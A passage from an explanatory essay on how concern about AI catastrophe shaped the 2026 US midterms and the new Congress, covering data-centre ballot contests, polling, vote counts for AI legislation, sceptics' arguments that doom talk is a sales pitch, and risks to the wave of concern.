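The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Chow wrote that anger over data centres had helped them and that political groups favourable to the AI industry had struggled (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). According to Mills, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests (2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The Cato Institute adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required officials to approve new sites (2026, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*).

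How much AI mattered to voters again depends on the question. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said in a Newsweek discussion that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor". Both can be true, since an issue can influence many voters but be the main reason for few of them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain of a world "spinning faster" and increasingly out of their control, which is a different concern from extinction.

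The new Congress will have more reason to legislate, though not necessarily about catastrophe. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the first AI-related measure to move after the election, a bill on infrastructure permits that would also protect people from the cost of data centres' electricity. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers were also considering federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", but had not agreed on which could pass or whether federal rules should override state laws.

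Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech at the start of December. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, he intends to reintroduce his bill in January. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and allow courts to imprison executives for decades. The same week as the speech, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to halt all development of the most advanced AI.

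In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts the votes needed for strict AI rules from a campaigner's point of view. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans, which he thinks is probably possible. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need about eleven Republican senators and forty Republican representatives. He names the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation as the events that did most to build support in Congress, and guesses that overcoming a veto will take another shock at least as great.

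### How sceptics read the year

Andrew Ng, who refused to sign the 2023 statement, has not changed his mind. In NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he argues that companies gain from talk of extinction because it brings them publicity, persuades investors that the technology is powerful, and encourages governments to restrict free models that compete with theirs. He called the Hugging Face incident a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and compared AI to aircraft, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. The comparison works for incidents that people survive and learn from, but the people he disagrees with fear one that nobody would survive.

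Other writers made the point about money more bluntly. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar case. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball regards the whole story as one the industry has imposed on everyone else.

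The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* answers the charge that these warnings are insincere. It points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that several company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, which counts against a sales motive. These are strong replies. But Amodei's long record also means that his warning isn't news in 2026. The evidence for his honesty is therefore a reason to learn less from his latest essay.

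The warnings were also poor marketing to the public. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that industry donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into the elections, mostly on the losing side. Investors, the audience Ng had in mind, may have reacted differently.

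Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims of AI companies, took a position between the two camps. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismissed the idea, which Coxon had raised on television, that humanity might be gone in five years. He also defended Coxon against falsehoods about him, and valued Coxon's post for showing some of the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus wrote that some of what Coxon said was true, some was speculative, and some was outside his expertise, and that journalists rarely told these apart.

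### What could bring this wave down

The simplest threat to this concern is a long period in which nothing goes wrong. There has not been one since July, as each month up to early December brought a new disclosure, resignation or capability result, so nobody yet knows how concern would change without them. Attention would very likely fall, as it did in 2024 and 2025. Public opinion might change less, because the public's general view of AI hardly moved even during the most alarming summer so far. Politicians' concern is more likely to fade than the public's, since they responded to the attention.

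Concern about AI is already dividing along party lines. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The causes include a Republican president calling the warnings a hoax, Elon Musk spending about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and Democrats campaigning against the technology companies and winning.

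Partisan sorting would not make the concern collapse, because people rarely give up a view that their own party holds. But it could stop the concern from spreading, and it would make laws depend on which party governs. Sorting is not certain. CBS found that views on AI did not closely follow party, and Republican senators such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led efforts to act. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon joined Sanders at a forum on AI in Washington in September. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals as recently as 2023, so the sides could change again.

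Company heads may stop warning. They signed a voluntary accord, and their valuations depend on the breakthroughs that Sanders wants to forbid. If Congress turns their warnings into binding duties, they will have a reason to soften them, as several did over SB 1047. Their stated concern would then fall even though their actual estimates of the risk had not changed. The public trusts them so little that it might not notice, but legislators often quote them. The companies disagree about regulation, though. One network of campaign groups has money from OpenAI's president and opposes strict rules, while its rival, which has ties to Anthropic, supports them.

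Phil Aroneanu, the director of Irreplaceable, thinks some people are hiding worry about AI rather than doubt, which would also be a case of Kuran's preference falsification. He told AP that even people who want no rules at all privately recognise that their position is untenable, and that when it breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". Wiblin likewise guesses that many more Republican senators are "quietly sympathetic". Both men are campaigners, so they have a motive to believe this, and hidden opinions are hard to check.

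Concern about AI catastrophe may be most at risk from a prominent claim that turns out to be wrong. The warning about encryption is the most exposed because it has a date attached. If months pass and the banks' systems still hold, people will remember that the companies and the National Security Agency asked them to take the warning on trust. They might then discount the July incident too, even though METR examined it from outside and a failed prediction about encryption would not be evidence about it. Klainerman instead expects concern to become excessive, with a "vocal and moralizing" movement, modelled on climate activism, that demands a complete halt to AI research. Such a movement would keep the subject in the news, but it would also keep giving sceptics overstatements to correct.
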